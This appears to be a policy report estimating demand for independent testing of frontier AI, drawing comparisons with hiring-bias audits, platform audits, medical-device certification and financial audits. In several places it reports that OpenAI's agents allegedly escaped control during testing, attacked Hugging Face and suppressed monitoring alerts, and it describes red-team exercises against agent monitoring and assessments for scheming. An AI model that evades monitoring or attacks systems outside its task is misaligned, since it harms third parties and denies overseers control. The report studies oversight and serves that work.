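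Few employers posted audits or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023. They searched as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent may not have been breaking the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one of them needs an audit, and each decides for itself whether it needs one. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null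 compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fines. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The number of published audits therefore understates how much auditing work the law created. The published results may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, while people in the auditing industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below it.

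For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year gathering every published audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500. Eleven auditors produced the reports, with more than half coming from just three (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI). Repeat business was also weaker than a yearly audit requirement would suggest, as the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023.

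Many of these audits were poor evidence about the tools. The law lets auditors use test data when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors used scores from a random-number function, which cannot be used to assess how the software treats people. More commonly, employers did not know the race or sex of some applicants, a problem that affected 83 percent of the audits.

Missing data can change a result considerably. Suppose 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men advance, which gives women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex and all were women who did not advance, the women's selection rate falls to 45/150, or 30 percent, and the ratio to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from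 one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28 percent of the ratios would have been below 0.8.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to correct any of this. It kept no central collection of audits and relied on complaints, although job seekers rarely know that software has screened them. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had handled complaints badly and carried out inaccurate compliance reviews. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026), a summary from a company that sells bias audits. The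 department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reproduced by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

Enforcement may now improve. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has since gained a larger budget and more technical staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. If employers follow that advice, auditors could get more work without any change to the law.

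AI developers have less room to claim that the new laws don't cover them. The American thresholds depend on computing power and revenue, and the companies well above both are well known. A developer close to 10^26 operations could still claim to be just under the threshold, which outsiders would find hard to disprove. Weak enforcement is a more serious parallel. Illinois relies on its attorney general, who will need staff able to recognize poor audits as well as missing ones. Illinois developers will also have the same motive as New York's employers to avoid unfavorable findings, since a published summary could help someone suing them over harm from a model.

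### Large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, each must hire an independent organization to audit its compliance with those duties every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the required confidence as "a reasonable level of assurance", an accountancy term for high but not absolute confidence. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". For either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them, according to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), which reproduces the article.

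Large accounting firms won much of this work. EY audited Facebook and Instagram in the first round, and KPMG audited TikTok. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also cites EY audits of several Google services, Pinterest and Snapchat. The scope of the audit probably helped these firms, because one organization has to examine everything from complaint handling and advertising to recommendation algorithms, across a multinational company and on a fixed timetable. Accounting firms have the staff and procedures for this. A small group that specializes in algorithms does not, but it could still work as a subcontractor. Article 37 requires the report to list any third parties the auditor consulted.

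Researchers have asked whether such audits look closely enough at the algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines first-round reports on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, including how they deal with the rules on recommendation systems. One rule requires platforms to offer users a feed that does not use profiling. An auditor could check this by confirming that the setting exists and reading the engineers' description of it. A more demanding check would be to create accounts with different viewing histories, switch the setting on and compare the feeds. If the feeds still differed, the setting might not be working. The paper favors adding algorithmic audits of this general kind.

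*Doing Audits Right?* discusses an earlier step, choosing what to examine. An auditor checking whether a platform removes illegal posts cannot read every post. A sample of user-reported posts would miss illegal posts that nobody reported, and someone with legal training has to decide which posts in the sample are illegal. Two auditors could give the same platform different grades only because they sampled differently.

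A single grade can also hide where a platform failed. A platform graded "negative" might handle complaints well but protect minors badly, and readers would need the full report to find that out.

The depth of these audits depends heavily on the auditor because the question they must answer under Article 37 is very broad. Illinois' compliance audit is similar, and developers there may hire the same accounting firms for the same reasons. Those firms can check records, approvals and deadlines, but they would need specialists to judge the biological and cyber tests that a developer promises in its framework. The EU's Code of Practice does more to bring in specialists because it calls for outside tests of the models themselves. Under the UK's Online Safety Act, which covers online platforms, a report by a "skilled person" helps the regulator, Ofcom, investigate a possible breach, so the inquiry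 can start from a particular suspicion instead of a list of every duty.

### Medical devices in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation produced more applications than the checkers could handle, whereas New York's law produced too few audits. To sell any but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national authority has designated. The regulation, which took full effect in May 2021, required notified bodies to get a new designation and manufacturers to get new certificates, even for devices that had been on sale for years.

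There were only 18 designated notified bodies in 2020. The number rose to 42 in 2023, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, their trade association. By February 2026 there were 52. The figures below come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveys every notified body for the European Commission.

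| Date | Applications since the start | Certificates since the start |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 |
| June 2024 | 25,987 | 8,900 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The gap between the columns is only a rough measure of the queue, because one application can lead to several certificates, manufacturers withdrew some applications, and almost 10,000 applications were for changes to existing certificates. But the early figures leave little doubt about the shortage. By October 2022, the notified bodies had issued about one certificate for every four applications.

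Manufacturers still wait a long time for certificates. In the 2026 survey, 62 percent of the notified bodies that had issued certificates for a manufacturer's quality-management system said a new one took 13 to 18 months. For certificates that also covered the product, 51 percent gave the same range and another 41 percent said it took longer. These periods begin when the manufacturer and the notified body sign a contract, which in about a third of cases happens more than two months after the application.

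The EU responded in March 2023 by extending the May 2024 deadline for older devices to the end of 2027 for higher-risk products and the end of 2028 for the rest. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by May 26, 2024. The number of applications rose by 5,563 between February and June of that year, the largest increase between any two of these surveys. The extension kept devices on the market, but it also delayed the income notified bodies could expect from certifying them. A firm that had hired assessors for the original deadline would have had to keep paying them in the meantime.

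The shortage of notified bodies was only one cause of delay. In February 2026, only 14 of the 52 bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. The most common reason they gave for refusing applications was that the device fell outside the body's designation, while a lack of their own resources made up about 6 percent of the reasons. A manufacturer cannot use a body's capacity in a different field, and a body that is short of staff may take longer without refusing anyone. The Austrian National Public Health Institute cannot separate the two effects from these answers.

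Designation also didn't guarantee a firm a large share of the market. Among the 41 notified bodies in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025, and half had issued 68 or fewer. Some manufacturers responded to the new rules by offering fewer products. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* cites an EY study for the Commission in which more than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges. The EU has since set maximum times for notified bodies' reviews in Regulation 2026/977, according to I3CGlobal's *EU MDR & IVDR Update*.

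The queue formed because the EU fixed a deadline before it had enough licensed checkers. The FRONTIER Act seems designed to avoid this, because its deadline for hiring an IVO depends on when the first one is licensed. Yet that single license would set the deadline for every very large developer, so a queue could still form. The EU's Code of Practice lets a developer proceed without an outside evaluator if there is a shortage. Illinois has a fixed date but no licensing system, so a shortage there would probably lead to weak audits rather than long waits, because a developer that can't find a good auditor will have to hire a worse one.

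### Financial controls at American public companies

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404(a), managers of a public company must assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give its own opinion. The auditor has to test many controls that it would ignore when auditing only the accounts.

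GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the audit agency of Congress, has the best recent figures on cost. Auditors do not itemize their fees for Section 404(b), so GAO measured how audit fees changed when companies lost their exemption. Among 98 companies, the median audit fee rose by $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year of the change. It had already risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies paid for a trial run, and it rose by another $47,000 the year after. In a separate comparison that adjusted for revenue, companies subject to Section 404(b) paid 19 percent more than exempt ones. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies.

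The first years were much more expensive. One study that GAO cites found that audit fees rose by more than 50 percent when companies became subject to the duty between 2004 and 2007, compared with about 8 percent for companies that were already subject to it. In 2007, the regulator changed the auditors' standard to remove procedures it considered unnecessary. In a 2013 survey, fees made up almost half of what companies spent on Section 404, and the rest went on staff, technology and travel.

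The burden was heaviest on small companies. In the early years, companies sized between $75 million and $250 million spent up to 0.56 percent of their revenue on audit fees, compared with up to 0.13 percent for those above $1 billion, according to figures in RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly delayed the requirement for the smallest companies, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. Congress later exempted newly listed companies for up to five years, and the SEC exempted many companies with low revenue in 2020.

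The SEC's staff had opposed going further. They studied companies with $75 million to $250 million in publicly held shares and found no specific evidence that the savings would justify weaker investor protection, according to Claims Journal's *Mid-size Companies Should Comply with Sarbanes-Oxley* (2011).

The audits' effect on the quality of the accounts is harder to measure. Researchers often count restatements, in which a company admits a material error and corrects its published figures. Exempt companies issued 62 percent of restatements in 2023, but they are also smaller and often younger, and such companies tend to have weaker controls anyway. An SEC analysis of 2014 to 2016 offers a somewhat fairer comparison. Among companies that were not newly listed, the smallest exempt group had material restatements at an average rate of 2.5 percent a year, compared with 2.7 percent for the next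 group up in size, which had to have the audit, so the outside check made no visible difference on that measure. Newly listed companies, which were exempt, had a rate of 4 percent, though their youth may explain much of it.

Auditors also missed most of the problems that later came to light. In a 2023 study of companies that later restated their accounts, 34 percent had received an adverse opinion on their controls during the period of the errors or the year before, and the other 66 percent had received a favorable one. The warnings were useful to investors, but a favorable opinion did not guarantee that the accounts were accurate. Several audit committee members nevertheless told GAO that the duty had made their companies more disciplined, a benefit that might not show up in a count of restatements.

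The main difference between this system and New York's is that somebody checks the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit under the SEC's supervision, registers audit firms, inspects them, writes their standards and can punish them. This oversight makes cheap, superficial audits risky for the firms that sell them, and companies say it also makes audits more expensive. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours spent testing controls at the company had risen from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's demands. The PCAOB replied that its standard had not changed since 2007 and that it had applied the standard consistently.

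The Illinois law creates no comparable inspector, although Brundage and colleagues want one for AI. The burden on small firms should matter less, because the Illinois duty starts at $500 million in revenue. Even the FRONTIER Act's lower tier covers only companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and $219,000 is about 0.02 percent of that. But a first AI audit may cost much more, because Section 404(b) added work to an audit companies already had, and most frontier developers have no such audit to build on.

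### A handful of clients and no settled standard

None of these laws is a close match for frontier AI. The Digital Services Act covers far fewer companies than each of the other three, but it still covers a wider range of businesses than the AI laws do. Only a handful of developers are above the AI laws' highest thresholds.

With so few developers, regulators will easily see who has skipped an audit, but auditors will have fewer chances to learn the work. A notified body that has certified hundreds of devices knows what a normal file looks like, while an AI auditor may see one or two developers a year. The auditor must also cover the cost of specialists, secure offices and test equipment from those few clients, and losing one could be ruinous. Researchers will also have trouble telling whether the audits work. GAO compared dozens of companies before and after they became subject to Section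 404(b) and still couldn't generalize from them, and a study of six AI developers would be even harder to generalize from.

The larger difference is probably that AI assessment lacks a settled standard. The PCAOB adopted a standard for auditing internal controls in 2004, the year the duty began for larger companies, and the regulation for device manufacturers sets out detailed requirements. But Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for outside assessment of AI developers as still at an early stage. They write that companies usually arrange access to non-public information through individual contracts and can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

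Auditors calculated results differently under Local Law 144 even though the law told them what to calculate. The city's impact ratio compares each group with the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1. Yet 54 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could be used for the comparison. The Illinois auditor will have to interpret a document that the developer wrote for itself, and each developer's document is different. If one developer promises to test for biological risks "regularly" and another promises to test every version before release, both could receive a clean report after doing very different amounts of testing.

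## How much testing work will the new laws create?

The laws passed so far will probably create full-time work for only dozens of testers, because they cover so few companies. If eight developers each bought one large outside assessment a year, the work would occupy about 16 people, while permanent teams at all eight would need 48 people.

Those figures cover direct demand, which arises when a law requires someone to use an outside tester. There is also indirect demand, when a developer buys evidence that no law requires because it may have to sign a public safety report, defend itself in court, find an insurer or win a government contract. Direct demand is still small in December 2026 because Illinois' audits are more than a year away, the EU's testing commitments bind only developers that signed the Code of Practice, and Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. Regulators also buy a little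 outside help. METR, for example, gets a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss-of-control risks.

### The field in 2026

METR raised commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The two sums are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. Still, METR has raised nearly five times the amount it said it could use in 2026, which its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) put at about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work.

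METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026, according to CNBC.

CNBC also reports that Vals AI grew from eight people to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million investment in August. The round valued the company at $400 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation*. Vals AI says its revenue has grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, but without a starting figure, revenue could still be small. The headline of Irregular's *Anthropic And OpenAI Pay This $450 Million Startup* (2025) suggests that investors were already interested in cybersecurity testing.

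Little of this money is evidence that laws create demand for testing. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, so its income mostly reflects what donors want to fund. Vals AI measures how well models do professional work, and a law firm choosing between two models might pay for that information even if no safety law existed.

The wider market for "AI assurance" is a poor guide to frontier testing for the same reason. The term can cover everything from bias audits of hiring software to tools that monitor a company's chatbot, so a firm could do well in this market without testing whether a model helps someone make a weapon. Sacra's *Vals AI*, a profile by an investment research firm, lists Patronus AI and Galileo as Vals's competitors. Patronus sells automated evaluators and monitoring, and Galileo's software applies safeguards as a product runs.

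### A worked estimate

The amount of direct work per year is the number of developers multiplied by the number of assessments each buys in a year and the person-months each assessment takes. A person-month is one person's full-time work for a month.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a large assessment in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone could detect it. If eight developers each bought one such assessment a year, they would need 8 × 24 = 192 person-months of work a year, or 16 full-time staff.

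The figure of eight is an assumption. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and METR's *Featured Research* lists five developers that took part in its pilot risk assessments. Together the lists contain seven companies, some of which may fall outside a particular law's definition.

The Apollo pilot is also a voluntary investigation of one type of risk, so a compliance audit might take more or less time. Financial audits offer a rough check. One audit committee member told GAO about audits that took 3,000 to 8,000 hours each. Eight audits of that size in a year would need between 13 and 36 full-time staff, assuming each works 1,800 hours a year.

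Many assessments are much smaller. In March 2026, METR described how one employee had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee each spent three weeks. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. If eight developers each bought one exercise the size of OpenAI's, the total would be 48 person-weeks, which is less than a year of full-time work for one person.

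The best available basis for estimating costs is the budget of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote independent audits. AVERI sought $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That is about $464,000 per person per year. A testing firm might have higher costs, because it may also need secure premises and large amounts of computing power.

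| Assumption | Work per year | Full-time staff | Annual cost at AVERI's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 developers, one three-week test by two people | 48 person-weeks | About 1 | $0.4 million |
| 8 developers, the same short test after each of four releases | 192 person-weeks | About 4 | $1.7 million |
| 8 developers, one Apollo-sized assessment | 192 person-months | 16 | $7.4 million |
| 8 developers, two Apollo-sized assessments | 384 person-months | 32 | $14.9 million |
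| 8 developers, a permanent team of six | 576 person-months | 48 | $22.3 million |
| 8 developers, four Apollo-sized assessments | 768 person-months | 64 | $29.7 million |
| 15 developers, a permanent team of six | 1,080 person-months | 90 | $41.8 million |

The estimated workload depends far more on the depth of each assessment than on any plausible error in the number of developers. An Apollo-sized assessment takes about 17 times as much work as the three-week exercise at OpenAI, and nobody expects that many times more developers to reach the highest thresholds soon.

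The staff figures count only time spent on assessments, but testers also have to design new tests and will have gaps between clients. If assessments took up only half their time, the work would need 32 staff instead of 16, and the cost would double.

Even so, this is a small market. At AVERI's rate, METR's new commitments alone could pay for permanent teams at all eight developers for about three years. A commercial firm trying to support itself with this work would compete with a well-funded nonprofit that doesn't charge for it.

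### Public reports and lawsuits

A developer may want outside evidence even where the law requires only a report. A large developer in California can lawfully report that it used no outside evaluators, but this looks bad if its competitors name several. The managers responsible for the report may also want someone to find mistakes in it before a regulator does. A new liability incentive in California could add to the demand.

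Lawsuits could have a stronger effect. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the Unfair Competition Law. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public when it claimed to test its models in secure environments with robust monitoring. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

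OpenAI said California's suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet.

Much of this case depends on whether OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards were true. The California Attorney General complains that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A developer that fears a similar suit has a reason to hire an outsider to inspect its monitoring systems, because the outsider's report would be harder to dismiss.

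The financial risk is hard to estimate. California wants injunctions, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than AVERI's annual cost for one employee. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI allegedly misled, and the surrender of profits might also far exceed $400,000. None of these remedies specifically requires outside testing, though a judge could order it as part of an injunction.

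OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors on the same day as the suit. ITPro writes that the company was "forced by political pressure", while the blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing it to do anything. The suit can't have started the negotiations, because CNBC reported in October that OpenAI was already finalizing contracts with assessors. No law required the agreements, but OpenAI was plainly under pressure, because it had signed the Accord in September and Bonta's office had served a subpoena in October.

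Litigation can also discourage testing. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosure that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might advise a developer to keep such results private or avoid commissioning the tests. Some New York employers similarly paid for bias audits and then declined to publish them. A lawsuit may therefore create more work for testers than appears in public reports.

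The Associated Press reports that at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users, including children. Those cases could create demand for consumer safety tests, which require different specialists from tests for catastrophic risk.

### Insurance and government purchasing

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and that insurance could follow. Insurers have to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it might be, but they currently have no trusted outside source for judging catastrophic AI risk. If licensed verifiers supplied one, insurers could price the risk and require regular assessments for cover. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he heads Fathom, a nonprofit that helped draft the bill.

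The argument is plausible, but an insurer would need an IVO's judgment of adequacy, and that part of the FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. An insurer that had only a compliance audit could respond to the uncertainty by excluding catastrophes from the policy. Fortune also reports that insurers or investors could push developers to get audited, and lists the AI Underwriting Company among AVERI's funders. Insurance may eventually bring testing firms income, but they shouldn't budget for it yet.

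Governments can create demand more directly by buying testing themselves. In 2024 the US Department of Defense gave Scale AI a one-year contract to develop a way to test the department's large language models, according to FedScoop. Here the organization using the AI pays the tester, so the tester does not depend on the developer for the contract. A government department could also ask for tests of a product built on someone else's model, which might create testing work involving companies that no frontier law covers. One contract is too little evidence to estimate how much of this work there will be.

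### What could reduce the demand

Developers will do much of the testing themselves. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports that a data firm, Glass.ai, identified 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic said the estimates were too low but gave no figures. Even 373 is almost eight times the 48 outsiders needed to staff permanent teams at eight developers. A developer can't replace a legally required auditor with its own employees, but it can run the experiments in-house and pay the auditor only to review them, which takes far less time.

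Developers can also test each other's models. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. This gave each company an outside assessment without a specialist tester. But a competitor has a commercial interest in the result, so a regulator may not accept its tests as independent.

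Government institutes also take some potential business, because they test models under voluntary agreements. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that governments are unlikely to meet the growing demand on their own. Scale AI had just won the right to do some of this testing, so it would benefit if governments accepted that argument. However, Brundage and colleagues have similar doubts about public capacity.

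Demand would also fall if several governments accepted the same assessment. Scale AI's agreement with the American institute was meant to let developers test a model once and share the results with institutes in other countries. If Illinois, the EU and the US federal government each required a separate Apollo-sized assessment, assessing eight developers would take 48 staff, compared with 16 if all three accepted the same one. The actual reduction would be smaller because Illinois calls for a check on the company's conduct and the EU's Code calls for tests of the model, though the same test logs could serve as evidence for both.

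Testers can save work by covering several developers in one project. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR did this with four companies in its Frontier Risk Report. It could use the same questions and methods for all four, but it still had to learn about each company's systems.

Federal preemption could remove the Illinois audits, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would replace them with federal audits and IVO assessments, so total work would probably increase. A freeze on state laws with no federal replacement would leave testers with only EU and voluntary work.

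The effect of automated evaluation is harder to predict. If AI agents halved the time an Apollo-sized assessment takes, the estimate would fall from 16 staff to eight. But in the Hugging Face investigation, METR rated its AI agents' judgment well below that of human researchers, and testers may use any time they save to run more tests. Sellers of testing software face a more immediate threat. Sacra points out that OpenAI and Google include evaluation tools in their own platforms, so customers that use a single provider have less need for outside tools.

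### What could increase it

If governments lowered the thresholds and 30 developers each needed an Apollo-sized assessment every year, the work would occupy 60 full-time staff. But smaller developers would probably ask for smaller assessments. Running the three-week exercise at 30 developers each year would take only 180 person-weeks, or the work of between three and four full-time staff.

A requirement to test every release would create more work, because the largest developers release models often. Some releases already get outside testing. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes its testing of OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024, and Apollo's *Scheming research* lists an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. METR's list of updates records six separate reviews, tests and red-teaming exercises at Anthropic between March and early November 2026. One assessment a year is therefore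 too low an estimate for the most active clients, although most of their assessments are probably much smaller than Apollo's pilot.

Testing each model only after it is finished may still be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that severe risks can appear during a company's internal use of a model and depend partly on the company's procedures and monitoring. Apollo would gain work if regulators accepted this argument, but the incident supports it, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If a developer needs a four-month assessment for each of four releases a year, a permanent team is cheaper anyway. Six people can do only three such assessments a year, so the fourth would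 require extra staff.

The largest increase could come from companies that build products on frontier models. A hospital that adapts a model to answer patients' questions hasn't trained a frontier model, so the three state laws don't require it to report. If 1,000 such companies each bought two weeks of one tester's time a year, the work would take about 38 full-time staff, more than twice as many as one Apollo-sized assessment at each of eight developers would need. But companies might say a testing requirement doesn't apply to them, as most employers that replied to researchers said of New York's hiring law. The work would also suit different testers, who might be experts in medicine without knowing anything about scheming.

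### Selling to very few buyers

A testing firm with only a handful of potential clients has little bargaining power. Suppose a firm employs 12 specialists and assigns six to each of two developers. If one developer leaves, the firm loses half its income but still has to pay all 12 while it looks for another client, and there may be only six other developers to approach. The developer loses much less, because it can hire another firm, rely on a nonprofit that works for free, or do more of the testing itself.

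The imbalance affects the testing as well as the fee. The developer can offer less access, a shorter timetable or a narrower set of questions, and a firm that needs the contract may accept. NPR describes evaluators as facing a "lopsided power dynamic" because no uniform rules govern their work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor may stop getting work if it publishes an unfavorable report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls the current funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable", partly because many are small enough to depend on one developer's regular contracts.

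Testers have some bargaining power, because a developer that wants to convince skeptics needs a tester they respect. Few testers have that reputation, and a nonprofit with METR's funding can afford to refuse bad terms. A law can help the other testers by setting a deadline, as the EU's medical device rules did for notified bodies. Illinois could produce a smaller rush at the end of 2027, when every large developer will need an auditor at about the same time. However, a developer that dislikes a good firm's terms may be able to hire a less demanding one.

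## Can a tester be independent of the developer that pays or admits it?

A tester can refuse a developer's money, but it can't examine an unreleased model or a company's internal systems unless the developer gives it access. Most outside testers of frontier models therefore depend on the companies they test, even if someone else pays them. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that auditors report far more honestly when the company neither chooses nor pays them and someone rechecks their work. No frontier AI law yet combines these protections.

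### How a tester loses its independence

Fees are the most obvious conflict of interest, and future fees can matter more than the current one. Suppose a developer pays a firm $1 million for this year's assessment and plans to renew the contract at the same price for four more years. If a harsh report ends the relationship, the firm loses $4 million, even if it received this year's fee in advance. Its staff could protect that income without lying, by choosing an easier test, accepting a doubtful explanation or putting the worst result in an appendix.

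Testers that charge nothing can still fear losing access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember behind two recent state laws on AI evaluators, says some evaluators have told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her without identifying the evaluators. Her account is second-hand and doesn't show how common the problem is, but Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for testing organizations, describe the same pressure. They add that media backlash after a reported incident could lead developers to hide information and testers to soften their conclusions.

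Developers also give testers credits to use their models for free. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) mentions credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Credits can't pay salaries, so they probably make testers less dependent on developers than cash would. But long tests of AI agents use a lot of computing power, and a nonprofit that lost its credits would have to run fewer tests or find a donor to pay for the computing.

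Individual employees can have conflicts of interest even if their organization has none. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some of the people with the necessary skills will come from AI companies, and that they usually can't sell their shares for a certain period. A tester who recently left a developer may therefore profit if its next model does well. A tester who hopes to work for a developer also has a reason to avoid offending it.

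Social ties are harder to list on a disclosure form. Psychologists have suggested that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. Embedded evaluators may be especially prone to this bias. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's six embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague. This should help the evaluators find problems but may also make them more reluctant to embarrass people they see every day.

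A tester may sell other services to the company it assesses. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, earned millions in consulting fees from it before Enron collapsed. In AI, a firm that assesses a developer's safeguards might also offer to repair them. It would then have a reason to find problems it can fix and to approve its own repairs the following year.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly to act as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group, Tom's Guide reports. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, according to Clubic, rule out evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but it still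 has an interest in Anthropic's products selling well, which a test of financial dependence could miss.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that who chooses and pays auditors affects what they report comes from Gujarat, India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit annual audits. Each factory hired and paid a certified private auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and sent the results to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

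The court had tried to prevent conflicts of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But regulators, auditors and factories all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

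Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for a package of changes that lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
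- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the colleges.

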